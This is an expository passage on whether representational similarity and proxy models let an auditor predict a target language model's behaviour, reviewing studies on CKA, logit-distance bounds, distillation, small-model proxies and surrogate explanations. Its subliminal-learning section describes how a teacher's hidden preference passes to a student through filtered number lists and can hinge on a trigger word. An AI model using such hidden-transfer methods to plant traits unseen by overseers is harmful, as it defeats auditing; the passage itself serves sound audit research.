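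In four writing tasks, two models each brainstormed ideas, and then each wrote a final answer after seeing both sets. Potter and colleagues measured how much information this answer shared with one the same model wrote using only its own ideas. A higher value means that the partner changed less. They then fitted the following equation to the results:

$$Y_{ij}=\alpha+\beta\,\mathrm{CKA}_{ij}+u_i+v_j+\varepsilon_{ij}.$$

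Y is the outcome for models i and j. The slope β is the expected change in the outcome when CKA rises by 1. The terms u and v account for the tendencies of individual models, and ε is the unexplained remainder. The last column of the table applies the equation to the lowest and highest WikiText scores, with u, v and ε set to zero.

| Writing task | Slope β, WikiText | Slope β, GSM8K | Predicted outcome, least to most similar pair |
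|---|---|---|---|
| Story | 0.053 | 0.057 | 0.31 to 0.35 |
| Fictional biography | 0.121 | 0.099 | 0.10 to 0.19 |
| Benefits of a holiday | 0.132 | 0.141 | 0.60 to 0.71 |
| Haiku | 1.310 | 0.688 | 0.73 to 1.80 |

All eight slopes are statistically significant, so similarity on encyclopedia articles or mathematics problems carries some information about unrelated writing tasks. But a slope does not measure the strength of a correlation, and it is hard to interpret without the baseline. For example, the WikiText slopes for biographies and holidays are nearly the same, yet the predicted outcome doubles for biographies and rises by only 18 per cent for holidays. A slope also depends on how widely the CKA scores are spread, so the difference between the two haiku slopes does not show that WikiText is the better predictor.

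### What a slope predicts about one pair

Suppose the auditor compares two pairs of models on the holiday task, and one pair's WikiText score is 0.1 higher. The slope of 0.132 predicts a difference of only 0.013 in the outcome. If ε has a standard deviation of 0.05 and the pairs are otherwise equal, the more similar pair will have the higher outcome 57 per cent of the time. With a standard deviation of 0.01, the figure is 82 per cent. The slope is the same in both cases, so she also needs to know the size of ε to judge how reliable the prediction is.

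The uncertainty is easier to see in the word-guessing game. For a pair with a similarity of 0.5, the equation predicts about 12 correct guesses out of 26. If every letter is equally difficult, chance alone gives a single run a standard deviation of about 2.5 guesses. Any result from 7 to 17 would then be unsurprising, and that range is wider than the 9 to 15 between the least and most similar pairs. Averaging many runs would reduce this noise but would not remove persistent differences between pairs with the same similarity.

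Potter and colleagues also ran a regression that controlled for whether the models were identical, came from the same family, used the same tokenizer (the component that splits text into units) or differed in size. Similarity was the strongest predictor of cooperation (coefficient 0.060, p = 0.001). They describe the outcomes as standardised and the similarity scores as rescaled from 0 to 1. If so, moving from the least to the most similar pair shifts the outcome by 0.06 of a standard deviation. If outcomes are also normally distributed, a pair at the top of the range would do better than one at the bottom only about 52 per cent of the time. One of their captions suggests that they rescaled the outcomes from 0 to 1 as well, in which case the shift is 6 per cent of the range.

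The low p-value means that an effect this large would be unlikely if similarity made no difference. With hundreds of pairs, a study can detect an average effect far too small to be useful for any one pair. To predict a target model's behaviour, the auditor would also need that model's own term in the equation (u or v), which she could estimate only by observing the model on the task she had hoped not to test.

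## Can models that match on one task differ on another?

Training adjusts a network's weights until its answers are right, but many different representations can lead to the same right answers. Two models that match on one task can therefore hold quite different information about another.

Researchers observed the mismatch in language models before they could explain it. *Comparing Representational and Functional Similarity in Small Transformer Language Models* (2023) trained small transformers of different sizes and starting weights on an artificial, hierarchical language, partly because of the need to audit models for unsafe behaviour. Models with similar representations did not always make similar predictions, and the results depended on the choice of representation. The *ReSi* benchmark and the study by Bo and colleagues later tested more measures on more models. Other researchers have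 since worked out how much freedom a task leaves for models to differ.

### What a task leaves undetermined

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, studied the simplest network that has a hidden representation. It multiplies the input x by one matrix of weights to get the representation h, and then multiplies h by a second matrix to get the answer:

$$h=W_1x,\qquad \hat y=W_2h.$$

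If we replace W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹, for any invertible matrix Q, the representation changes but every answer stays the same, because the two changes cancel out. The representation can also hold information that W₂ discards.

The toy models from the first section show the second kind of freedom. Each receives a picture's colour and shape as two numbers, each +1 or −1, and has to report the colour. Model A passes both numbers on to its two neurons, B multiplies the shape by ten, and C drops the shape. If each model's head reads only the colour neuron, all three compute the same function, but a new head could recover the shape from A or B but not from C.

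Braun and colleagues divide the solutions with the lowest possible training error into four types, according to what else they minimise. In the table, X holds the training inputs.

| Type of solution | What it minimises besides the error | Hidden representation |
|---|---|---|
| General | Nothing | Almost arbitrary |
| Least-squares | ‖W₂W₁‖² | Almost arbitrary |
| Minimum representation-norm | ‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖² | Fixed up to rotation or reflection |
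| Minimum weight-norm | ‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖² | Fixed up to rotation or reflection |

The least-squares condition limits the size of the overall function but not how that function is split between the two layers. Braun and colleagues showed how little this restricts the representation. They took a network that links items to their places in a hierarchy and chose weights that arrange the items' hidden representations in the shape of an elephant, and the network still solves the task perfectly. For the last two types, the training data determine how similar every pair of inputs is inside the network, so only the orientation of the whole cloud of points can vary.

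In the toy example, all three models are least-squares solutions, but only C has the minimum weight norm. Two minimum weight-norm solutions to the same task would be equally good starting points for a new linear head on any other task, though often only because both dropped the same information.

Braun and colleagues prove that in these networks, neither good performance on new inputs nor robustness to noise in the inputs narrows the possible solutions, because both depend only on the overall function. Robustness to noise in the weights does narrow them, to those with minimum representation norm. The next table shows the effect of both kinds of noise on the toy models, with a standard deviation of 0.1 for every input or weight.

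| Model | Sum of squared weights | Mean squared error, noisy inputs | Mean squared error, noisy weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| C (shape missing) | 2 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| A | 3 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| B (shape stretched) | 102 | 0.01 | 1.03 |

Noisy weights make B no better than a model that always answers zero, which would have an error of 1. The head should give B's shape neuron no weight, but noise gives it a small one, and the neuron's values are so large that its contribution outweighs the rest of the answer. Adding noise to the pictures instead would show no difference between the three models.

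This freedom also affects the usual similarity measures. Braun and colleagues compared the representations of networks as they drifted at random through the set of perfect solutions. The accuracy of linear regression in predicting one network's representation from another's depended mainly on the types of solution, and much less on whether the two networks computed the same function. RSA scores that involved a least-squares solution fluctuated while the network's answers stayed constant.

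Nonlinear networks can also predict the same labels with very different representations. Braun and colleagues trained a network with 1,024 hidden neurons to recognise handwritten digits, then altered its weights until its activations for 1,024 training images formed a picture of two elephants, while requiring its predicted label for every training image to stay the same. But they had to search for this network deliberately. The original network, which they trained from small starting weights, had a representation that reflected the digit classes. The experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training produces networks that match in their predictions but differ this much in their representations.

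### Nearly equal probabilities, different representations

A label says little about how a model reached it, so it would seem safer to compare the probabilities that two models give to every possible answer. Many classifiers and language models compute these from a final representation f(x) and a vector g(y) for each possible answer y:

$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{\exp\big(f(x)^{\top}g(y)\big)}{\sum_{y'}\exp\big(f(x)^{\top}g(y')\big)}.$$

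A language model's possible answers are the tokens that could come next. If two language models have representations of the same size and give exactly the same probabilities on every input, then by a known theorem an invertible linear map turns one model's representations into the other's. The theorem requires the vectors f(x) and g(y) in one of the models to span the whole feature space, which is only possible if there are more answers than dimensions. Language models usually meet that requirement, since they have tens of thousands of tokens and a few thousand dimensions.

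If two models agreed exactly on next-token probabilities, any linear head that works on one model's last layer would have an equivalent on the other's, whatever task the head is for. Separately trained models never agree exactly, so this guarantee is useful only if it still holds when their probabilities differ slightly.

In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) prove that two models can have dissimilar representations even when their output probabilities are close as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is closely related to the loss that most classifiers and language models minimise. They construct two models that both place each input near the vector for its most likely answer. The second model uses the same answer vectors as the first but assigns them to different answers, so classes that are neighbours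 in one model are far apart in the other. Lengthening the answer vectors makes both models more confident and their probabilities converge, but their input representations do not change.

| Length of the answer vectors | Divergence between the models | Mean canonical correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8866 | 0.0006 |
| 9 | 0.0369 | 0.0004 |
| 18 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 |

The last column shows the average CCA correlation between the two representations, which would be 1 if an invertible linear map turned one into the other. The correlation stays near zero even when the probabilities are almost identical.

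The divergence can stay small despite the difference because it gives unlikely answers very little weight. Suppose a classifier sees a spaniel and gives "spaniel" a probability of 0.9998, "terrier" 0.00019 and "lorry" 0.00001. A second classifier swaps the last two probabilities. The divergence between them is only 0.0005 nats, yet the first classifier rates "terrier" 19 times as likely as "lorry", and the second does the reverse. An auditor who sampled 100,000 answers from the first classifier would see "terrier" about 19 times and "lorry" about once.

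To guarantee that models with similar outputs have similar representations, one has to compare the logarithms of their output probabilities, where a given proportional change counts as much for an unlikely answer as for a likely one. Nielsen and colleagues define a distance of this kind, based on how much the differences in log-probability vary across inputs and answers. If this distance is at most ε, the dissimilarity between M-dimensional representations, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at most 2Mε. For a model with 4,096 dimensions, ε would have to be below about 0.00012 for the bound to fall below 1 and rule anything out. The bound was too loose even for their two-dimensional models of CIFAR-10 photographs.

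Two of those CIFAR-10 models had nearly the same loss on test images, 1.19 and 1.18, but a mean canonical correlation of only 0.55. One placed trucks between cars and ships, while the other placed them between cars and horses. The divergence between their output distributions was above 1.1, so this pair is evidence about models with similar performance, not about models that assign nearly equal probabilities. On small artificial tasks, wider networks learned distributions that were closer to each other and representations that were more similar, so these differences may be smaller in large models.

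A sequel by many of the same researchers, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, uses a simpler distance. The logits u(x) are the scores f(x)ᵀg(y) before the model turns them into probabilities, shifted so that they average zero for each input. The squared distance is

$$d_{\text{logit}}^{2}=\mathbb E_x\lVert u(x)-u'(x)\rVert^{2}.$$

For the spaniel photograph alone, the squared logit distance between the two classifiers is 17, while the divergence is 0.0005. A small divergence limits the logit distance if every answer has some minimum probability, but only very weakly. With a minimum of 0.00001, the upper limit on the squared distance in this example is about 28,000.

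The 2026 paper also proves a bound that comes close to what an auditor wants. Suppose a linear head on the first model's representation gives exactly the right probabilities for some other property of the input, such as whether a message asks for help with a crime. Then the divergence between those probabilities and the predictions of the best linear head on the second model is at most

$$\tfrac12\,\lVert A\rVert_{\text{op}}^{2}\;d_{\text{logit}}^{2}.$$

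A is the matrix that builds the head's weights from the first model's answer vectors, and ‖A‖_op is the most it can stretch any vector. The auditor could work out A from the proxy alone. If the logit distance is 0.1 and ‖A‖_op is 1, the limit is 0.005 nats. If the property depends on directions that hardly affect the proxy's next token, ‖A‖_op might be 20, and the limit at the same logit distance would be 2 nats. A limit of 2 nats is useless for a yes-or-no question, because a head that always answered 50 per cent would be within 0.69 nats.

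To measure the distance, she would need every logit from both models, including those of tokens that neither model produces in practice. The bound also applies only to the best possible head, not the one the target model uses.

Distillation, which trains a student network to copy a teacher's outputs, shows that the choice of distance matters in practice. Nielsen and colleagues used artificial images of birds from 33 classes to train teachers whose representations also encoded 33 attributes, such as the colour of the crest. Students trained to minimise the divergence classified the birds as accurately as the teacher, but new linear heads could recover the attributes from these students only slightly more often than chance (3 per cent). When students minimised a version of the logit distance instead, the heads came within 17 percentage points of the teacher's accuracy.

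The CIFAR-100 results support the same conclusion. The two kinds of student had accuracies of 48 and 49 per cent, but their mean canonical correlations with the teacher were 0.52 and 0.76 respectively. A student can therefore copy its teacher closely on one task but lose most of what the teacher could contribute to another.

### Equal accuracy, unequal reuse

Meng, Austin and Achim, whose idea of a task-relevant state appeared earlier, directly tested how what a network learns on one task affects later tasks. They trained pairs of networks on the same source task. In each pair, one network learned only that task, while the other also learned to predict a label that captured distinctions the later tasks would need. They then froze the encoders and replaced the heads with new ones trained for the later tasks.

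On CIFAR-100, Meng and colleagues compared nine pairs of networks whose performance on the source task differed by only 0.0036 on average. On the later tasks, the networks with the extra label scored 0.1718 higher, averaged over tests with 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 labelled examples per state. When the source task was ordinary classification, the accuracies were again close, at 75.4 and 76.0 per cent, but later performance differed by about 8 percentage points.

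Full supervision shrinks such gaps. In a separate experiment with five training seeds, the extra label gave an advantage of 0.1715 with few examples but only 0.0241 with the full set. The 95 per cent interval for the second figure runs from −0.026 to 0.099, so a moderate advantage could remain. Both encoders must have contained much of the information that the later tasks required, but a head needed many more examples to extract it from one of them.

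The extra label does not always help. On Shapes3D, a set of computer-generated images of simple objects, every network reached 100 per cent accuracy on the source task, but the networks with the extra label did worse on later tasks, by 0.037 with few examples and by 0.003 with full supervision. The later tasks used different distinctions, which suggests that the ranking of two matched models can depend on the later task.

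A further test varied how fine the extra label was. The coarsest label grouped all five classes of each CIFAR-100 superclass together, while the finest kept them separate. All the networks met the same standard on the source task, but performance on the later task rose from 26.7 per cent with the coarsest label to 32.1 per cent with the finest for one architecture, and from 28.1 to 32.6 per cent for another. This fits the theory of nested tasks.

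Meng and colleagues also tested coordinate consistency, described earlier, by reversibly changing the coordinates of a single frozen representation. Later performance stayed at 0.41 when they applied the same change to every image, but fell to 0.015 when they applied a different change to each image. Undoing the changes restored the original score exactly.

These results show that models with similar accuracy on the source task can differ greatly on later tasks. They are weaker evidence of how large the differences usually are, because the researchers trained half of the networks to do well on particular later tasks. Two models from different developers may differ by less or by more.

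### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In all of these cases, models that match on one task can still differ on another. Cloud and colleagues (2025) found the reverse, which they called subliminal learning. A student model picked up a teacher's behaviour on one task by copying the teacher's outputs on a completely different one.

In a typical experiment, the researchers tell a teacher model in its system prompt (the instructions that precede a conversation) that it loves a certain animal. The teacher then continues lists of three-digit numbers. The researchers discard any output containing anything but numbers and fine-tune a student model on the rest, without the prompt about the animal. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it names the teacher's favourite far more often than it did before fine-tuning. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the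 GPT-4.1 models, and for a few animals in the open model Qwen2.5-7B. They did not find it when the teacher and the student came from different base models.

They also proved a theorem about models that start from the same weights. Suppose the teacher takes one small gradient step, Δ_T, to reduce some loss L. The student then takes one small step to bring its outputs closer to the teacher's on any inputs at all. If the student minimises the squared difference between the outputs, and J describes how those outputs respond to small changes in the weights, then its step is

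$$\Delta_S=\alpha J^{\top}J\,\Delta_T,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta_S\cdot\Delta_T=\alpha\lVert J\Delta_T\rVert^{2}\ge 0,$$

where α is positive and depends on the size of the step. The student's step therefore never points away from the teacher's. Because the teacher moved in the direction that reduces L fastest, the student's step cannot increase L either, as long as both steps are small enough. If the teacher learned to prefer owls, copying its number lists cannot make the student like owls less.

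The argument requires both models to have the same starting point, because the same J has to describe both. It also assumes that the student copies the teacher's output scores directly, without filtering. In the language-model experiments, the student instead learns from sampled and filtered text over many steps, and the teacher's preference may come from a prompt rather than a gradient step.

A more basic objection is that the theorem can hold even when almost nothing transfers. The student's step could be nearly at right angles to the teacher's, in which case L would hardly change. The theorem also covers only the loss that produced the teacher, so the student may move away from the teacher on other behaviours. For example, suppose a model has two weights, θ₁ and θ₂, both initially zero. Its number output is 2θ₁ − θ₂, its preference for owls is θ₁ + θ₂, and a third behaviour, such as politeness,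 is θ₂. Training the teacher to prefer owls moves both its weights to 1. Training the student to copy only the teacher's number output moves the student's weights to 0.4 and −0.2, so its politeness falls while the teacher's rises.

| Behaviour | Starting model | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number output | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Preference for owls | 0 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Politeness | 0 | 1 | −0.2 |

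The student matches the teacher perfectly on numbers. It has moved a tenth of the way towards the teacher on owls, as the theorem allows, but away from it on politeness. In a student from another base model, the preference for owls might depend on θ₂ alone, and copying the same numbers would then reduce that preference.

The theorem still rules out the possibility that training one model to imitate another on one kind of input makes it worse by the standard used to train the other model. But we cannot use it to predict how strong the effect will be in language models, because that depends on how closely the two behaviours are linked in the weights, which only experiments can measure.

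### How robust is subliminal learning?

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiments under many more conditions in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, is a low-compute form of fine-tuning that freezes each weight matrix and learns a correction to it. The correction's rank limits how many independent directions it can have. Cloud and colleagues had used rank 8 for their open models.

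The new study fine-tuned each student on 10,000 lists of numbers and then asked it 50 questions, 100 times each. Transmission was strongest at intermediate ranks. For Qwen2.5-7B, a preference for cats transferred best at rank 8 and a preference for eagles at rank 64, while a preference for dolphins did not transfer at any rank. Transmission disappeared when the researchers fine-tuned all the weights. Nief and colleagues also found transmission in Gemma 3 but not in Llama 3.1, so a shared base model is not enough by itself to produce it.

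The system prompt mattered just as much. The following table gives the share of the student's answers that mentioned a wolf after it was trained at rank 32 on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher. Nief and colleagues report a baseline of 8.9 per cent for the original model.

| System prompt during fine-tuning | Tested with Qwen prompt | Tested with no prompt | Tested with ChatGPT prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
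| "You are Qwen…" | 50.4% | 12.9% | 19.9% |
| None | 2.3% | 16.0% | 18.8% |
| "You are ChatGPT…" | 0.7% | 13.0% | 95.7% |

The two large values occur where the student was tested with the same named prompt as in training. The other figures seem to reflect the test prompt more than the teacher. For example, students mention wolves in nearly 20 per cent of answers under the ChatGPT prompt, whether they were trained with the Qwen prompt or with no prompt. The 19.9 per cent is therefore poor evidence that the trait carried over in weaker form.

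Nief and colleagues then switched the LoRA correction on and off at individual tokens. Switching it on only at the word "Qwen" in the system prompt recovered most of the effect, while switching it on at every other token produced very little. The student had learned that word as a trigger for the teacher's preference.

They conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile by-product of the fine-tuning method. Their evidence is good for the open models they tested. It is less decisive for the OpenAI models, where Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably, because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works. The effect can also be strong despite being fragile, since one small change of prompt raised the rate from under 1 per cent to over 95 per cent.

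### What a common origin adds to a similarity score

A high similarity score is better evidence if the auditor's proxy and target models are both fine-tuned from the same base model than if they are unrelated. The neurons of the two models started out identical, so she can compare their activations directly instead of searching for a rotation or linear map that makes them fit. Brief fine-tuning also leaves less of the freedom that Braun and colleagues describe, because the two models did not develop their representations independently.

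A common origin also makes it more plausible that both models get from the features of one task to the answers of another in the same way, as the distance bound for approximate matches assumes. There is some reason to accept this assumption for closely related models, but little for models with separate histories. Even in closely related models, fine-tuning may have changed how one of them gets from features to answers. For example, a developer might have fine-tuned the target model on requests for help with a crime and left its handling of abusive messages almost untouched.

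Two models with identical weights can behave differently if their prompts differ. In the number experiments, the teacher can be the same network as the untrained student, with an extra instruction in its prompt that changes its behaviour. To compare two related models fairly, the auditor therefore has to test them with the prompts that people will use. With no system prompt, the Qwen student that favours wolves mentions them in 13 per cent of its answers, as does a student trained with the ChatGPT prompt. With the default Qwen prompt, the first student mentions wolves in half of its answers and the second in less than 1 per cent.

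## Can a smaller or open model stand in for the model under audit?

The companies behind the most widely used language models keep the weights private. An auditor who wants to look inside one usually has to study an open model instead, often a small one because it costs less to run. This proxy seldom shares an origin with the target model, so she can't assume that both handle their inputs the same way. She can still measure how well the proxy predicts something about the target, but what she can claim depends on what she measured. A proxy that predicts the target's answers may not predict which parts of the input drive them, how new training data would change the target, or whether its actions are correct.

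### Agreement on answers and agreement on reasons

In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) compared eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. They ran five small open models themselves and used the other six through an API, an online service that returns a model's outputs but not its activations. Some of those six were larger Llama models whose weights are public.

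The main test was BoolQ, a set of 3,270 true-or-false questions, each with a passage that contains the answer. For each question x, the researchers computed the model's log-odds:

$$\ell(x)=\log P(\text{true}\mid x)-\log P(\text{false}\mid x)=z\cdot v.$$

Here z is the model's final representation of the question, and v is a fixed direction, the difference between the model's vectors for the two answers. The log-odds therefore measure how far z points towards "true", and an outsider can compute them from the few token probabilities that some APIs reveal.

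To measure agreement in predictions, Chlenski and colleagues took the squared correlation, r², between two models' log-odds across the questions. For attributions, they deleted one sentence of the prompt at a time and recorded how much the log-odds changed, then calculated r² between the two models' changes. For the five models they ran themselves, they could also examine how each deletion moved the representation. If Δz is that movement, the change in log-odds is

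$$\Delta\ell=\lVert\Delta z\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert\cos(\Delta z,v),$$

so they compared the size of the movement and its alignment with v separately. They also compared attention, the weights with which a model draws on earlier parts of the text.

| What the researchers compared | Pairs of models | Lowest r² | Median r² | Highest r² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions | 55 | 0.097 | 0.718 | 0.956 |
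| Attributions | 55 | 0.031 | 0.451 | 0.826 |
| Average attention to each sentence | 10 | 0.747 | 0.904 | 0.984 |
| Size of the internal movement | 10 | 0.639 | 0.843 | 0.904 |
| Alignment of the movement with the answer | 10 | 0.050 | 0.201 | 0.296 |

Including a sentence rather than deleting it tends to move two models' representations by similar amounts but in different directions relative to the answer. Suppose the movement has a length of 10 in both models, and its dot product with a vector v of length 1 gives the change in the log-odds of "true". If the cosine between the movement and v is 0.2 in one model and −0.1 in the other, the sentence raises the log-odds by 2 in the first model, supporting "true", and lowers them by 1 in the second, supporting "false".

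Attention is even less informative. It was very similar across models, but one model's average attention explained almost none of the variation in another model's attributions (median r² of 0.002). An auditor who could inspect only the proxy might find a clear attention pattern and reasonably expect the same pattern in the target, but she would still know almost nothing about which sentences drive the target's answers.

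### Why agreement in predictions looked so high

The first abstract of *Surrogate Fidelity*, from June 2026, states that agreement in predictions "substantially overstates" agreement in attributions. The fuller analysis traces much of the gap to the mixture of true and false questions.

The mixture raises the score the same way mixing dogs with cars raised linear CKA in an earlier example. Suppose two models both have average log-odds of +2 on questions whose answer is "true" and −2 on those whose answer is "false", with equally many of each. Each model's log-odds vary around these averages with a standard deviation of 1, independently of the other model's. The two models' log-odds are then related only through the right answer, and r² is 0.64 across all the questions but zero among questions with the same answer. Attributions don't get this boost because they compare two versions of the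 same question, so the average for that answer cancels out.

Chlenski and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on subsets of BoolQ.

| Questions | Median r², predictions | Median r², attributions |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| Correct answer is "true" | 0.498 | 0.428 |
| Correct answer is "false" | 0.407 | 0.429 |
| "True", and both models are right | 0.214 | 0.559 |
| "False", and both models are right | 0.197 | 0.508 |

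The gap nearly closes within each answer and reverses when both models are right. The reversal is partly due to selection, because keeping only correct answers narrows the range of log-odds, which tends to lower their correlation. The conference abstract of *Surrogate Fidelity* calls agreement in predictions "necessary but insufficient" for carrying findings from one model to another. The reversal still counts against "necessary", because two models can agree moderately well on what drives an answer while their confidence hardly correlates.

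A high r² also doesn't guarantee that the two models give the same answers. If the target's log-odds were always 3 lower than the proxy's, r² would be 1, yet the models would disagree on every question where the proxy's log-odds lay between 0 and 3. The auditor would have to compare the models' answers directly.

Agreement also depended heavily on the task. On WinoGrande, where a model chooses which of two words fills a blank, the median r² for the same eleven models was 0.224 for predictions and 0.152 for attributions. An auditor who measured agreement on BoolQ and assumed it held for WinoGrande would have been badly wrong, even though both tasks offer two answers and the measure is the same. Agreement on attributions also fell at a finer level of detail, from a median of 0.451 when the researchers deleted sentences from BoolQ prompts to 0.168 when they deleted single words.

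Some individual explanations carried over better. Chlenski and colleagues used Qwen 2.5-14B to predict which sentence of a passage mattered most to GPT-4o. On the third of prompts where one sentence most strongly supported the answer, Qwen picked the right sentence 82 per cent of the time, compared with 29 per cent for chance and 63 per cent for choosing the sentence with the most words in common. On the remaining prompts, Qwen was right only 47 per cent of the time. Its confidence in its answer did not help to identify the prompts on which it was reliable.

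These results validate claims about answer scores and the effects of deletions for reading, inference and fill-in-the-blank questions with a fixed set of answers. They do not cover free-form replies or harmful requests. The study also had to leave out the Claude and GPT-5 families because their APIs reveal no token probabilities, so an auditor of those models could not run even the test of predictions in this form.

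### How well small models predict the effect of training data

Developers also often use small models to predict how a change in the training data would affect a large model, because they can't afford to train the large model on every option. In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) tested this practice by training language models with 40 million to 760 million parameters on each of ten collections of text. They measured each model's loss on six test sets. For each test set, they correlated the small models' ten losses with those of the largest models.

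The models with 57 million parameters used 175 times less computing power than the largest models, but the losses of the two sizes generally rose and fell together. The losses of the models with 40 million parameters, which used 370 times less computing power, still closely tracked those of the largest models on four test sets, but less closely on SQuAD and TriviaQA, which both test question answering.

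Small proxies could be useful even on tasks where they did no better than guessing. On HellaSwag, which asks for the likeliest continuation of a short description, and COPA, which asks about causes and effects, their losses still correlated strongly with those of the large models. This is possible because loss can improve before accuracy does. Suppose a model gives the right option a probability of 0.20 after training on one collection and 0.24 after training on another, while a wrong option has 0.30 both times. The model gets the question wrong either way, but its loss is 1.61 after the first collection and 1.43 after the second.

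Ten collections give only a rough estimate of a correlation. If the true relationship is roughly linear and the ten points give a correlation of 0.9, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.62 to 0.98.

An average over a test set can also hide differences between questions, so Khaddaj and colleagues repeated the comparison for individual test items. On HellaSwag, the small model's loss tracked the large model's on the great majority of items, which shows that the agreement was not just a product of averaging. On SQuAD, the item-level match was much less consistent. A good match on average loss could therefore mislead an auditor who wants to know how new training data would change a model's response to one kind of request.

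In a further experiment, Khaddaj and colleagues used image classifiers to estimate how much each training example affected a large classifier's outputs. They then checked how well those estimates predicted the large classifier's outputs after it was trained on different subsets of the data. With ImageNet photographs, the correlation between predicted and actual outputs was 0.21 when the estimates came from the large classifier itself, and at worst 0.19 when they came from proxies up to 1,000 times smaller. The proxies did nearly as well as the large classifier, but both predicted its outputs only weakly.

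Khaddaj and colleagues found that small language models can often predict how the loss of a 760-million-parameter model will respond to different training text. An auditor could use this kind of evidence to judge whether a new data source is likely to make a model better or worse at a task, but it would not show that the large model gives the same answers as the small one.

### When small training runs mislead

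Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) apply a harder test to proxies in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* They argue that a developer will tune a large target model's training settings to suit the data, so a small proxy should predict which data work best after that tuning. They compared 23 text collections, using proxies with 70 million to 125 million parameters and targets with up to 1 billion, and tuned the targets separately for each collection.

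The usual practice is to train every proxy with the same settings. Wang and colleagues found that a slight increase in the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, could reverse the ranking of two versions of the same web dataset. They explain this with an approximation for a single step at learning rate η:

$$\Delta L\approx-\eta a+\tfrac12\eta^{2}c.$$

ΔL is the change in loss on the test data, a is how closely the training step points in the direction that would reduce that loss, and c is the curvature of the loss along the step. Suppose dataset A has a = 1 and c = 10, and dataset B has a = 0.8 and c = 2. At a learning rate of 0.01, one step reduces the loss by 0.0095 with A and 0.0079 with B, so A looks better. At 0.1, B looks better because the loss falls by 0.07 with B and only 0.05 with A.

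To fix this, they train the proxies with a learning rate 10 to 100 times lower than usual, so that a dominates. They prove that, with high probability, this preserves the ranking of two datasets in sufficiently wide random-feature models, a simplified kind of network. In the experiments, the rank correlation between proxies and tuned targets was below 0.75 at standard learning rates and above 0.92 at very low ones.

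If the proxy and target scores were jointly normal, the proxy would rank about 22 per cent of the 253 pairs of datasets in the wrong order at a rank correlation of 0.75, and about 12 per cent even at 0.92. These would mostly be pairs with similar scores, so choosing wrongly between them might matter little. With standard learning rates, however, picking only the few datasets that the proxy ranked highest could raise the target's loss by more than 0.25 compared with the best choice.

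Wang and colleagues validated a claim about rankings of training data, using loss on varied text and accuracy on five benchmarks of common sense and general knowledge. Their results matter when a developer cites small training runs as evidence that a change in data was harmless, because the same proxy can support opposite conclusions at two reasonable learning rates. An auditor therefore needs to know whether the developer's conclusion holds at other learning rates.

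### Testing a proxy before using its explanations

Explaining a large model through its API is expensive because common methods need about a thousand queries for each input. LIME and Kernel SHAP, for example, remove random parts of a text, record how the model's answer changes, and fit a simple formula that predicts the answer from which parts remain. The formula's weights are the explanation, and the explanation's fidelity is the share of altered texts for which the formula correctly predicts the model's answer.

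In *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) build an explanation from the answers of a cheap proxy model and apply it to an expensive model. This may not work for every pair of models, so they screen the proxy in two stages.

They run the main test once for each task. On a sample of inputs to which both models give the same answer, they compare the proxy's explanations with those made from the target itself:

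$$d_i=q_{\text{proxy}}(x_i)-0.9\,q_{\text{target}}(x_i).$$

Both values of q measure how well an explanation predicts the target's answers around input xᵢ. The proxy passes if the 95 per cent confidence interval for the average of d lies entirely above zero, meaning its explanations are at least 90 per cent as faithful as the target's own. The researchers recalculate the interval after each new input, up to a maximum of 50. These repeated checks give a poor proxy more chances to pass by luck than a single check would.

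After that, the method quickly checks whether the two models give the same answer to each new input. If they don't, it discards the proxy's explanation and queries the target instead.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on twelve models. On average, 98.9 per cent of the passes were correct, so the repeated checks seem to have done little harm in practice. For GPT-4o, the method cut the cost of explanations by 90.5 per cent. The next table compares the fidelity of LIME explanations of GPT-4o made from its own answers with that of explanations made from Qwen 2.5-7B's answers.

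| Dataset | From GPT-4o | From Qwen | Qwen as a share of GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences from film reviews (SST) | 91.7% | 89.6% | 98% |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 88.0% | 80.8% | 92% |
| Natural Questions | 97.7% | 89.4% | 92% |
| Large Movie Review | 78.4% | 70.9% | 90% |
| Fake News | 84.0% | 78.3% | 93% |
| Web Questions | 90.1% | 84.3% | 94% |

"Over 90 per cent fidelity" therefore refers to the last column. On the longer film reviews, the proxy's explanations predicted only 71 per cent of GPT-4o's answers.

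A formula can also achieve a high ratio without explaining anything. Suppose GPT-4o kept its original answer for 80 per cent of the altered exam questions. A formula that always predicted the original answer would then score 80 per cent, or 91 per cent of GPT-4o's own result, without identifying any important words. *Faithful to What?* describes a related failure in networks that predict numbers, where a simple surrogate can match a network closely and still miss what makes the network better than simpler models.

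In one practical test, Liu and colleagues used explanations from the proxy and from GPT-4o itself to remove unimportant examples from GPT-4o's prompts while keeping at least 90 per cent of its performance. Averaged over eight sets of questions, they could remove 46 per cent of the examples by random deletion, 55 per cent using the proxy's explanations, and 60 per cent using GPT-4o's own. The proxy therefore achieved about 91 per cent of GPT-4o's result, but only 65 per cent of its improvement over random deletion. In another test, removing misleading examples from prompts, the proxy did almost as well as GPT-4o and much better than chance.

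These results seem more favourable than the median r² of 0.451 for attributions in *Surrogate Fidelity*, but the studies measured different things. An explanation can predict most answers if it weights the most important words correctly, even if its other weights are poor. Liu and colleagues also kept only inputs on which the two models agreed. Better results on such inputs would fit Chlenski and colleagues' finding that attributions agreed more when both models were right.

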